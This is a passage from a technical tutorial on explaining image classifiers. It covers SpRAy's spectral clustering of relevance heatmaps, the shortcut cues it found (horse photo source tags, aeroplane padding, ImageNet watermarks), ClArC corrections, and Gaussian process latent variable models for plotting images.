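If wᵢⱼ is the similarity between heatmaps i and j, the matrix W contains all the similarities. Each heatmap's degree is the sum of its similarities to the others, and the matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal. The Laplacian is

L = D − W

Suppose four heatmaps form a chain in which the similarities between neighbours are 1, 0.1 and 1. The degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so the Laplacian has rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1.1, −0.1, 0), (0, −0.1, 1.1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. By far the largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups and therefore two strategies.

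To see why this works, give each heatmap i a number vᵢ. Then

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summing over all pairs

This sum is small when similar heatmaps have similar numbers. It is zero if all the numbers are equal, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1). It separates the first two heatmaps from the last two, and its eigenvalue is small because only the weak link connects the two pairs. Without that link, two eigenvalues would be exactly zero, one for each disconnected group. If the link were as strong as the others, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The two largest gaps would be equal, so the number of groups would be unclear.

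An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the heatmaps, using each one's entries in the first few eigenvectors as its coordinates. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain why they chose spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, suggest it may be partly because the method can find groups with irregular shapes. In a long chain, for example, each heatmap resembles its neighbours but the two ends may look quite different.

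For the PASCAL VOC experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues set the similarity of two heatmaps to 1 if either was among the other's nearest neighbours, and to 0 otherwise. They also used a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts the similarities for the degrees. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so they can be compared across categories with different numbers of images. For the chain, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.091, 1.909 and 2.

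*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives a general version of SpRAy that can use heatmaps from any explanation method, such as occlusion or Integrated Gradients, not only LRP. This version rescales the heatmaps before clustering, which should keep a strong and a weak prediction with the same pattern in the same group.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which contains 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 categories. The first, a Fisher vector classifier, is an older design. It describes small patches of a photograph, summarises the descriptions over the whole image and over seven smaller areas, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The second was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

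They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not.

| Classifier | Horses | Mean of all 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 80.45% | 59.99% |
| Fine-tuned network | 81.60% | 72.12% |

The network was much better overall than the Fisher vector classifier, but the two were practically equal on horses. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's marked a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the photograph. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing that about a fifth of its horse photographs had such a tag. The tags were there because these photographs came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

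Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, so the horses were a test of whether SpRAy could find a known problem. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the analysis identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions
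- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

A person would probably count the two tag groups as one strategy. SpRAy presumably separated them because shrinking photographs of different shapes to the same square puts the tag in different cells.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves and to the network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The photographs clustered by colour and composition, so the tag, which covers few pixels, had little influence. The tag was prominent in the Fisher vector heatmaps because the classifier relied on it.

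To confirm this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

Both classifiers found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles. Photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network may simply recognise that view more easily. Erasing the hurdles would be a more direct test of whether the classifiers use them as a cue than comparing heatmaps.

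Lapuschkin and colleagues also ranked the 20 categories by their second eigenvalue, since a low value suggests separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second. To identify boats, the classifier relied on the water, as in the example in the first section, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the category. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

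### The padding around the aeroplanes

SpRAy also found a problem that manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 categories had missed. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands above and below the picture. A small group of aeroplane heatmaps had high relevance in these bands.

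To test whether the network really used the padding, they replaced it with a mirror image of the photograph's content, sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise, or cropped the photograph so that it needed no padding. All five changes lowered the average aeroplane score of photographs that contained aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, and much less than a random colour.

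They then tried the same changes on photographs without aeroplanes. Padding in a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping reduced it. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which need it at the sides. This makes sense because a photograph of something in the sky seldom shows buildings or trees above or below it.

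The comparisons with cropping and noise are less informative, because cropping removes part of the photograph and noise makes it look unfamiliar, and either could lower the score for unrelated reasons. Sky blue and a random colour are both plain, so the difference between their scores is better evidence that the network treated the bands as sky. The padding was still a secondary cue, since most of the relevance in the network's aeroplane heatmaps fell on the aeroplanes.

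Lapuschkin and colleagues made the network's heatmaps using LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that Sixt and colleagues later found to give nearly the same heatmap for different categories. The heatmaps alone would therefore be weak evidence that the padding mattered specifically to the aeroplane score, which makes the tests more important.

### Phases of a video game

SpRAy can also be used on images that don't belong to a category. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to networks that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Heatmaps for 931 frames of the game formed two or three groups, while the frames themselves formed many small ones. The largest heatmap group covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller group came from the end, after the network had dug a tunnel through the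 wall and sent the ball above it, where the ball scores quickly without further help.

In Video Pinball, the heatmaps formed about three groups, which again matched phases of play. The network moved the ball by nudging the virtual table and kept it passing over a scoring switch. None of the phases involved the flippers, the levers a player normally uses to hit the ball. This strategy is effective in the Atari version, but a real pinball machine would stop the game after a few strong nudges.

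### What the grouping can miss

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue stays in the same place across images. Suppose each heatmap has four cells. A tag in the first cell gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the same tag in the second gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and a horse in the third gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Any two of these heatmaps are 1.41 apart, so the two tags are as far from each other as a tag is from a horse. Shrinking the heatmaps to two cells gives (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the two tags identical, but this would not help if the tag moved to the opposite corner.

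Medical scans are often more suitable. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to a classifier of brain scans, in which the same structures lie in roughly the same place for every patient. It argues that skull-stripping, the routine removal of the skull from a scan, leads the classifier to learn a shortcut. It also averaged the heatmaps in each group, which is useful only when a cue has a consistent position.

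When a cue's position varies between images, researchers can group the images by the relevance of the network's internal units instead. A convolutional filter that responds to tags does so anywhere in the image, so adding up its relevance over all positions gives both tag images the same value. This also helps with overlapping cues, such as the texture and colour of the same background, which a pixel heatmap cannot separate. Delzer and Bender computed the relevance of internal units with concept relevance propagation, the variant of LRP that can follow one filter at a time.

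Another limitation is that SpRAy finds differences between images. If every horse photograph had carried the tag, all the heatmaps might have highlighted it and formed a single group. Something similar happened with aeroplanes. The Fisher vector classifier relied on empty background in the upper half of the picture, but the eigenvalues gave little sign of this. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed it only by looking closely at a t-SNE plot of the heatmaps.

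The groups also depend on the heatmap method, but the heatmaps that look best to a person do not always give the best groups. Delzer and Bender found that easily readable heatmaps of faces sometimes produced useless groups, while less attractive heatmaps of a simple artificial dataset produced excellent ones. Grouping requires heatmaps that share a cue to be similar to each other and different from the rest, whether or not a person can interpret them.

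Finally, someone has to name each group and decide whether its strategy is acceptable. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the horse strategies "without any human interaction", but the algorithm only grouped the heatmaps. People recognised the tag and the hurdles, and decided that a copyright notice is not a valid reason to call something a horse. Such decisions can be difficult because they depend on what the classifier is for. A hurdle is a misleading cue for a classifier that has to recognise horses anywhere, but a reasonable one for sorting photographs of riding competitions.

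Even a well-named group of heatmaps is only a hypothesis about what the model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how an intervention exposed the original Clever Hans. A commission of experts had apparently verified the horse's abilities, but the horse failed when Oskar Pfungst arranged for the questioner not to know the answer. Removing the source tag or changing the padding tests an image model in the same way.

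### Searching a thousand ImageNet categories

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 categories but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore scored each category by how well its groups separate. The score is the ratio of between-group to within-group scatter, also used in Fisherfaces, averaged over several ways of clustering the heatmaps. For example, on a single coordinate, the groups {0, 1} and {9, 10} have a ratio of 40.5, while {0, 1} and {2, 3} have a ratio of 2.

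They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. They then coloured all the validation images and checked whether the network wrongly classified them as that digit. For five digits, the network's accuracy fell below 30%, and SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images. The score was misleading for two other digits. The network for 8 often classified coloured images as eights, but its score was close to zero. The network for 1 had a high score, although colour caused comparatively few errors.

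For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the researchers checked 103 categories by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a category contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the ranking was little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring categories also contained such cues. The researchers judged what was suspicious by looking at the images, so these results measure how well the score matches their judgement, not how often the network depended on the cues.

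The search found several candidates:

- a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks
- the heads of shop mannequins in the category "stole"
- two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin script
- many nearly identical pictures of the same laptop
- a grey border with a watermark around mountain bikes

Anders and colleagues also grouped images by relevance in the network's internal layers. The laptop images separated best by relevance at the pixels, but the images of swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct groups at that layer contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third showed a questionable cue, the bare upper bodies of men, so the most distinct group is not necessarily the most suspicious.

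A simpler approach would be to skip the heatmaps and look for unusual activations. Anders and colleagues tested this by adding a small patch of pixels to training photographs. In one version, they added it to a quarter of the aeroplane photographs. In the other, they added it to photographs from other categories and changed the labels to "airplane", as an attacker might. A method designed to detect such attacks found the relabelled images perfectly but was barely better than chance at finding the patched aeroplanes. A patched aeroplane produces activations similar to those of other aeroplanes, while a relabelled photograph of a dog does not. The test used a small network with an accuracy below 50%, so a stronger one might behave differently.

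In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the search for Clever Hans strategies from classifiers to unsupervised models, which learn from images without labels. Engineers often build several classifiers on the features of one such model, so a misleading cue in those features could affect every classifier, even if each has its own carefully labelled dataset.

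### Removing a cue from a trained model

When a group of heatmaps reveals a misleading cue, developers can delete the affected images and retrain the model. But this also removes whatever else the model could have learned from those images, and retraining may require a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives, which they call class artifact compensation (ClArC).

The augmentative version adds the cue to images from other categories and continues the training. If cars and dogs carry the source tag as often as horses do, the tag no longer helps to identify horses. The projective version needs no further training. It inserts a step into the network that removes the cue from the activations:

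h(x) = x − v(vᵀ(x − z))

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 that represents the cue, and z is the average activation of images without the cue.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for horses and one for tags, and the score is the first unit's activation plus twice the second's. An image of a tagged horse has activations of (3, 2) and a score of 7. If v is (0, 1) and z is (3, 0), the projection changes the activations to (3, 0) and the score to 3. An image of a horse without a tag, with activations of (5, 0), keeps its score of 5.

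The method depends on finding the right direction. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the horse without a tag would become (4.28, −0.96) and its score would fall from 5 to 2.36. Anders and colleagues took v from the weights of a linear classifier trained to distinguish images with and without the cue, but such weights can be misleading, as in the signal lamp example. According to Delzer and Bender, Pahde and colleagues therefore make much the same correction but compute v from the covariance between the activations and the cue labels, which they find more accurate when the activations are noisy.

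Removing even an accurate direction can cause harm if the network also uses it legitimately. Delzer and Bender point out that the projection applies to every category, although a cue that is misleading for one may be valid for another. A later version, right-reason ClArC, addresses this by training the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. Engineers can restrict the penalty to certain categories.

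### Rare and subtle cues in a 2026 test

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply the labels that these repairs need. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and a known misleading cue that together divide the images into four groups. From each of four datasets, they kept only 1,000 training and validation images and made the cue very reliable. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's typical cue value, so the two exceptional groups contained ten images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue was skewed in only one class.

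SpRAy did very well on artificial images of a small square, where the cue was the brightness of the background. Nearly all of its labels were correct. Results for less obvious cues were worse:

- Smiling faces: the cue was a watermark that varied from faint to bold. SpRAy placed 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there.
- Tissue samples: the cue was a colour difference between two hospitals. The labels were usable in only one version of the dataset, where about a third of those for healthy tissue were wrong.
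- Blond hair: the cue was the person's gender, and SpRAy gave no usable labels in either version.

The watermark result is striking because SpRAy's first success was finding a copyright notice. In PASCAL VOC, however, the notice was either present or absent, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had it.

In some of these failures, SpRAy may have missed the cue that the researchers had planted but found another that the network did use. In the tissue samples, it picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to belong to the same class. Among the blond and dark-haired people, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Altering the background and measuring the change in the score could show whether the network used it.

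The successful cases also took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender tried many layers and settings and then drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have reached the same results.

They then repaired the networks with true labels and with SpRAy's labels. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four groups. A network that relies entirely on the cue in a symmetric dataset would score 50%, because it would be right about two groups and wrong about the other two.

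| Dataset | Before repair | Projection, true labels | Projection, SpRAy labels | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, SpRAy labels | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
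| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy's labels usually gave a smaller improvement than the true labels, and with the penalty method its labels made the follicle classifier worse. Small differences in the table mean little because, for most of the datasets, the researchers chose their settings with only two validation images from each of the rarest groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, in the last column, needs no group labels. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the method adds the image to the training set as a correction. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025)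 takes a similar approach.

The method had the best or second-best result in eight of the nine tests in which the other methods used true labels. But Bender helped to develop it. The teacher in the experiment was also a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, which nobody would have in practice. A human expert would have to replace it and make 4,000 judgements, one for each of the four altered versions of 1,000 images.

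## Gaussian process latent variable models: plotting images in a learned space

Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries of their groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. A Gaussian process latent variable model (GP-LVM) can produce such plots. It assigns each image a point in a latent space, usually two-dimensional, and learns a smooth function that turns any point in that space back into an image. Lawrence (2003) introduced it in *Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models for Visualisation of High Dimensional Data* as a non-linear extension of PCA.

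The method relies on images varying in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Dimensional Reduction with the Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, Lawrence (2007) gives the example of a 64 by 57 pixel image of a handwritten six. Rotating the six changes many of the 3,648 pixel values, but one number, the angle, describes the result. Real sixes also differ in thickness and position, so describing them takes a few more numbers.

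### A probability distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of points, the function's values jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, usually with a mean of zero. A covariance function specifies how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between x and x′. Values at points 0.1 apart then have a correlation of 0.995, so they are almost equal. At a distance of 1 the correlation is 0.61, and at a distance of 3 it is 0.01. Functions drawn from this distribution are therefore smooth, and a value in one place reveals almost nothing about values far away.

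GP-LVM uses one such function per pixel, which maps a point in the latent space to the brightness of that pixel. Unlike in ordinary regression, we know only the outputs, which are the images, so the method must find the inputs. It averages over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows and looks for the inputs that make the images most probable.

Suppose there are N images of D pixels each. The matrix Y contains one image per row, with the mean image subtracted, X contains the latent positions, and K contains the covariance for every pair of positions. The log-likelihood is

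ln p(Y | X) = −(DN/2) ln 2π − (D/2) ln|K| − ½ tr(K⁻¹YYᵀ)

The second term favours placing images close together, because the determinant |K| shrinks as the distance between them decreases. The third term penalises placing different-looking images close together.

### The best distance between two images

With only two images, we can find the best positions by hand. Scale each image so that its average squared pixel value is 1, and let ρ be their normalised correlation, the average product of their pixel values. (The mean image has to come from a larger collection, because subtracting the mean of just two images would make each the negative of the other.) If there is no noise, K has rows (1, k) and (k, 1), where k = exp(−d²/2). Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of pixels and dropping the constant gives

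−½ ln(1 − k²) − (1 − ρk) / (1 − k²)

This is highest when k = ρ, so the best distance is

d = √(−2 ln ρ)

For a correlation of 0.9 the best distance is about 0.46, and for a correlation of 0.1 it is about 2.15.

| Distance in the plot | Log-likelihood per pixel, ρ = 0.9 | Log-likelihood per pixel, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.20 | −88.20 |
| 0.46 | −0.17 | −3.96 |
| 2.15 | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| Very large | −1.00 | −1.00 |

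For the dissimilar pair, a distance of 2.15 is barely better than a very large one. Long distances in the plot are therefore much less informative than short ones, because they show that two images differ but give little indication of how much.

If the correlation is negative, maximising the likelihood moves the images apart without limit, because this covariance function is never negative. *Probabilistic Non-linear Principal Component Analysis with Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (Lawrence, 2005) adds a penalty on the squared coordinates, which keeps the points near the origin. The penalty also fixes the scale of the plot. Without it, we could double every distance and get the same likelihood by making the covariance function twice as wide.

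With more images, the preferred distances may be incompatible. If each of three images has a correlation of 0.9 with the other two, they can form a triangle with sides of 0.46. Four such images would all have to be the same distance from each other, which is impossible in a plane. The method then has to compromise, as any other method of plotting in two dimensions would.

No formula gives the best positions for a large collection, so Lawrence starts from the PCA coordinates and moves the points step by step in the direction that increases the likelihood. He adjusts the noise level and the width and height of the covariance function at the same time. For two images, each step moves the points closer together if k is below ρ and farther apart if k is above ρ.

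### A linear covariance function gives PCA

If the covariance function is instead the inner product of the two positions plus noise of variance σ², then K = XXᵀ + σ²I. There is now an exact solution, which Lawrence shows to be equivalent to PCA:

X = ULVᵀ, with lⱼ = √(λⱼ − σ²)

The columns of U are the leading eigenvectors of YYᵀ/D, with eigenvalues λⱼ. L is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries lⱼ, and V is any rotation.

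The four two-pixel images from the eigenfaces section show the equivalence. Their deviations from the mean are (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the eigenvalues of YYᵀ/D are 9, 1, 0 and 0. With one latent dimension, the most likely noise variance is the average of the three discarded eigenvalues, ⅓. Multiplying the leading eigenvector, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), by l = √(9 − ⅓) = 2.94 gives the latent positions 1.47, −1.47, 1.47 and −1.47. These are the coordinates on the first principal component, rescaled. As before, the images (7, 6) and (6, 7) share a position.

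The rotation V is arbitrary, so the axes of the plot have no meaning of their own. This is also true of GP-LVM with the covariance function exp(−d²/2), which depends only on distances.

### Tests on oil flow, digits and faces

Lawrence measured the quality of a plot by giving each point the category of its nearest neighbour and counting the errors. The method never used the categories to place the points, so a low count means that it separated the categories without labels.

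The first dataset contained twelve simulated measurements from an oil pipeline for each of three types of flow. The second contained 3,000 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each 16 by 16 pixels. The table shows the errors.

| Method | Oil flow, 100 points | Oil flow, 1,000 points | Digits, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 20 | 162 | 780 |
| Kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA | 13 | – | – |
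| Metric multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve distances | 6 | – | – |
| Generative topographic mapping, which uses a fixed grid of latent points | 7 | 11 | 158 |
| Full GP-LVM | 4 | 1 | – |
| Sparse GP-LVM | – | 24 | 208 |

On the digits, the error rate was 26% for PCA, 6.9% for the sparse GP-LVM and 5.3% for generative topographic mapping. Lawrence ran each experiment on the two larger datasets only once, so the table doesn't show how much the counts would vary between runs.

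The full model was too slow for the digits because each optimisation step inverts K, which takes time proportional to N³, or about 27 billion operations for 3,000 images. The sparse version bases the mapping on an active set of 100 images and then places each of the others separately. On the oil data, using the sparse version raised the number of errors from 1 to 24.

Lawrence also fitted a one-dimensional model to 1,965 video frames of a face, because frames from a smooth video should lie along a curve. He generated a series of artificial faces by moving along the latent line and compared them with the nearest real frames. Ideally, the artificial faces would change smoothly from one to the next.

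In another test, he removed 20% of the pixels from 400 handwritten twos and used the model to fill them in. It got 35.9% of the missing pixels wrong when it treated brightness as continuous and 23.5% when it treated each pixel as either ink or blank. Assuming every missing pixel was blank gave an error rate of 51.5%. Even the faulty reconstructions often looked like a handwritten two, so a realistic image is weak evidence that the model has recovered the original.

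### What the shading shows

Lawrence's plots have a grey background that is lighter where the model is more certain which image belongs at a point. The variance at a point x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

where the vector k contains the covariances between x and the positions of the training images. All pixels share one covariance function, so a single shade can represent the uncertainty about the entire image.

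The variance is 0.001 halfway between the two similar images in the example, 0.43 halfway between the dissimilar ones, and approaches 1 far from any image. The predicted image at each point is the mean image plus a weighted sum of the training images' deviations from it. It looks like a double exposure halfway between two images with no others nearby, and fades to the mean image far from all of them. Readers can tell from the shading that such pictures should not be treated as realistic.

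However, the original method treats the latent positions as exact, so the shading shows uncertainty about the mapping but not about the positions. A plot can therefore understate the overall uncertainty.

### Distances that follow the data

A straight line between two points in the plot often crosses a region without data. Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues (2014) demonstrate this in *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* with 200 rotated copies of a handwritten digit. The images they generated along a straight line between two latent points resembled the average of the whole dataset instead of a turning digit.

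They correct the distances by measuring how much the image changes along a path:

length = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G γ′(t)) dt, with G = E[J]ᵀE[J] + DΣ

Here γ is the path and J contains the rate at which each pixel changes as the point moves. The matrix Σ represents the model's uncertainty about those rates, so paths are longer where the model is uncertain.

Suppose images of 100 pixels lie on a circle of radius 3 in the plot. Along the circle, the model predicts with no uncertainty that each pixel changes at a rate of 0.5 or −0.5, so G is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and each unit of distance in the plot counts as √25 = 5. Inside the circle, the expected rates are 0 but their variance is 1, so G is 100 and each unit counts as √100 = 10. Between opposite points on the circle, the half-circle has a length of 9.4 × 5 = 47 and the straight line has a length of 6 × 10 = 60, so the shortest path follows the data. Without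 the uncertainty term, the straight line would have a length of zero, because the expected image does not change along it.

*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) confirms that shortest paths avoid empty regions if the uncertainty there is large enough. PCA doesn't need the correction, because its covariance function is linear. *Expected path length on random manifolds* (2019) shows that a linear covariance function makes the metric G the same everywhere, so the shortest paths are straight.

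Tosi and colleagues also tested the corrected paths on 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable. They generated 50 images along each path and measured each image's distance to the nearest real photograph. Along the corrected path, these distances were about as large as the model's average error on its training photographs, while along the straight line they were much larger except near the ends.

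The correction uses only the expected value of G instead of its whole distribution, which Tosi and colleagues warn can be misleading. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (2022) explains that the resulting length differs from the expected length of the path, although the two agree when the data have many dimensions, as images do.

### Tracking a person's pose

GP-LVM suits human poses because a pose consists of many joint positions, but a few numbers can describe a repeated movement such as walking. According to Tosi and colleagues, Urtasun and colleagues used the method in 2005 to track a person's pose in a video. Their tracker favoured small movements in the latent space from one moment to the next, which helps rule out implausible changes of pose.

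This works best if short distances in the latent space correspond to small changes of pose. Tosi and colleagues tested this on recordings of a person doing jumping jacks, using joint positions instead of video images. Moving in a straight line between two latent points drastically changed the length of the forearm, which should stay constant. Along the corrected path, the forearm stayed close to its true length.

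### Starting points and Bayesian versions

A GP-LVM's likelihood usually has several local peaks, so the final plot depends on the starting positions. Lawrence showed this with the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral in three dimensions. When he started from PCA, the model got stuck at a local peak with a log-likelihood of −534.0 and did not recover the sheet. It recovered the sheet, with a log-likelihood of −45.2, when he started from Isomap, a method that estimates distances along the data by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

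The likelihood can therefore help users choose between plots of the same data, but a gap or fold in the best plot they have found could still result from the starting positions. Running the method from several sets of starting positions would show which features are stable.

In 2010, Titsias and Lawrence introduced a Bayesian version that gives each image a probability distribution over positions instead of a single point. It usually has a separate width for each latent dimension, so it can switch off unneeded dimensions. Later versions train on small batches of images and can use a neural network to predict each image's position, which lets them handle larger collections. They summarise the mapping with inducing points, a small set of artificial data points whose values are learned. *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds* (2025) notes that the Bayesian version copes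 better with small datasets but has more settings to optimise, which sometimes prevents it from converging.

Most Bayesian versions approximate the latent positions and the mapping as independent, although they depend on each other. For example, an image could lie on the left under one mapping or on the right under the mirrored mapping. The approximation would also combine the left position with the mirrored mapping, which produces the wrong image. Because such combinations fit the data badly, the approximation tends to cover only one of the mappings and underestimate the uncertainty.

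Tretiakov, Filippi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, instead make each image's position depend on the mapping. They tested this on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Compared with the independent version, it reduced reconstruction error on new images by about 2% on MNIST and 3% on Fashion-MNIST. Its plot of Fashion-MNIST was also clearer, with footwear at one end of a crescent and trousers and dresses at the other.

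The uncertainty in their model rose faster with distance from the data, as it should. But the evidence that its uncertainty is better calibrated on images is weak. With either version on MNIST, intervals that should have contained 95% of the true pixel values contained about 92.5%. The new version also needs considerably more memory, and Tretiakov and colleagues say its reconstructions do not look obviously better.

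### Model collapse

A GP-LVM can also fail by putting very different images in nearly the same place. *Preventing Model Collapse in Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as latent positions that become too similar, or that lose or distort important features of the data. The paper identifies two causes.

A badly chosen noise variance can make the latent positions collapse to zero. In the linear model, this follows from the formula for l. With the four two-pixel images, a noise variance of ⅓ gives positions of ±1.47. Fixing the variance at 4 shrinks them to ±1.12, and fixing it anywhere above 9 puts all four images at zero, because the model treats every difference between them as noise. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a non-linear model of MNIST. The latent coordinates collapsed to zero when they fixed the noise at increasingly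 large values, but not when the model learned the noise level.

The other cause is an inflexible covariance function. With exp(−d²/2), similarity always falls with distance, so the function fits repeating patterns poorly. Li and colleagues replaced it with one that can approximate any covariance that depends only on the difference between two positions. They then measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in the latent space belonged to the same category.

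| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 36.5% | 26.7% |
| Bayesian GP-LVM | 56.7% | 27.1% |
| GP-LVM trained in batches | 34.4% | 25.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 64.3% | 26.6% |
| Li and colleagues' model | 79.5% | 29.0% |

The new model did best on both datasets, but every method did poorly on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten categories would be right about 10% of the time. The similarity between two photographs' pixels evidently depends on much besides the objects shown, such as the background and lighting. A plot fitted to raw photographs is therefore unlikely to show how a classifier tells their subjects apart.

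### The same cautions for t-SNE and UMAP

Most two-dimensional plots of images or network activations now come from t-SNE or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both place points so that nearest neighbours in the original data tend to stay close together. Unlike GP-LVM, t-SNE does not learn a function that turns points back into images, and neither method normally shades the areas where the plot is uncertain.

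The size of a group in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how much its images vary. t-SNE converts the distance d from one image to another into a similarity proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), and chooses a separate scale s for each image so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. If the images in one group are 1 apart and those in another are 10 apart, the images in the second group get scales ten times as large. The similarities within the two groups are then the same, and the plot will tend to show the groups at the same size. UMAP also adjusts its scale to each point's neighbours.

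Gaps between groups are unreliable for another reason. The similarity is about 10⁻²² at 10 times the scale and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at 20 times. Both are effectively zero, so the difference between them does little to make the method draw the second gap wider than the first. The arrangement of distant groups may depend mostly on the starting positions and on settings such as the number of neighbours.

The area a class covers in a GP-LVM plot can also mislead readers about how many images it contains. In Lawrence's plot of digits, the ones occupied only a thin line, although they were as numerous as any other digit. He suggests that ones need less space because they are easier to model, and contrasts his plot with a plot of similar digits made by the predecessor of t-SNE.

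A plot can mislead by putting dissimilar images side by side or by separating similar ones. Researchers measure the first error with a score called trustworthiness and the second with one called continuity. GP-LVM's smooth mapping discourages the first error, because nearby points must produce similar images, but does less to prevent the second. Mumtaz, Flower and Nabney (2014) use both measures in *Multi-level Visualisation using Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*. They argue that a single plot may not show all the structure in a dataset, so they divide the first plot into regions and fit a new GP-LVM to each.

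### From a map of images to a map of a classifier

A GP-LVM fitted to pixels models those images, not a classifier trained separately on them. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) points out that GP-LVM is not a classifier, and trains a support vector machine on the latent positions to obtain one. The plot helps explain that combined system, because the latent positions are the support vector machine's only input. To learn about a separate network, we have to fit the GP-LVM to something the network computes, such as its activations.

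The three-pixel classifier in the first section shows how much this matters. Image A looked like B but got its score in much the same way as C did. Taking one pair at a time, we can calculate the best distance between the two images with the formula √(−2 ln ρ), using either the pixel values or the contributions to the score.

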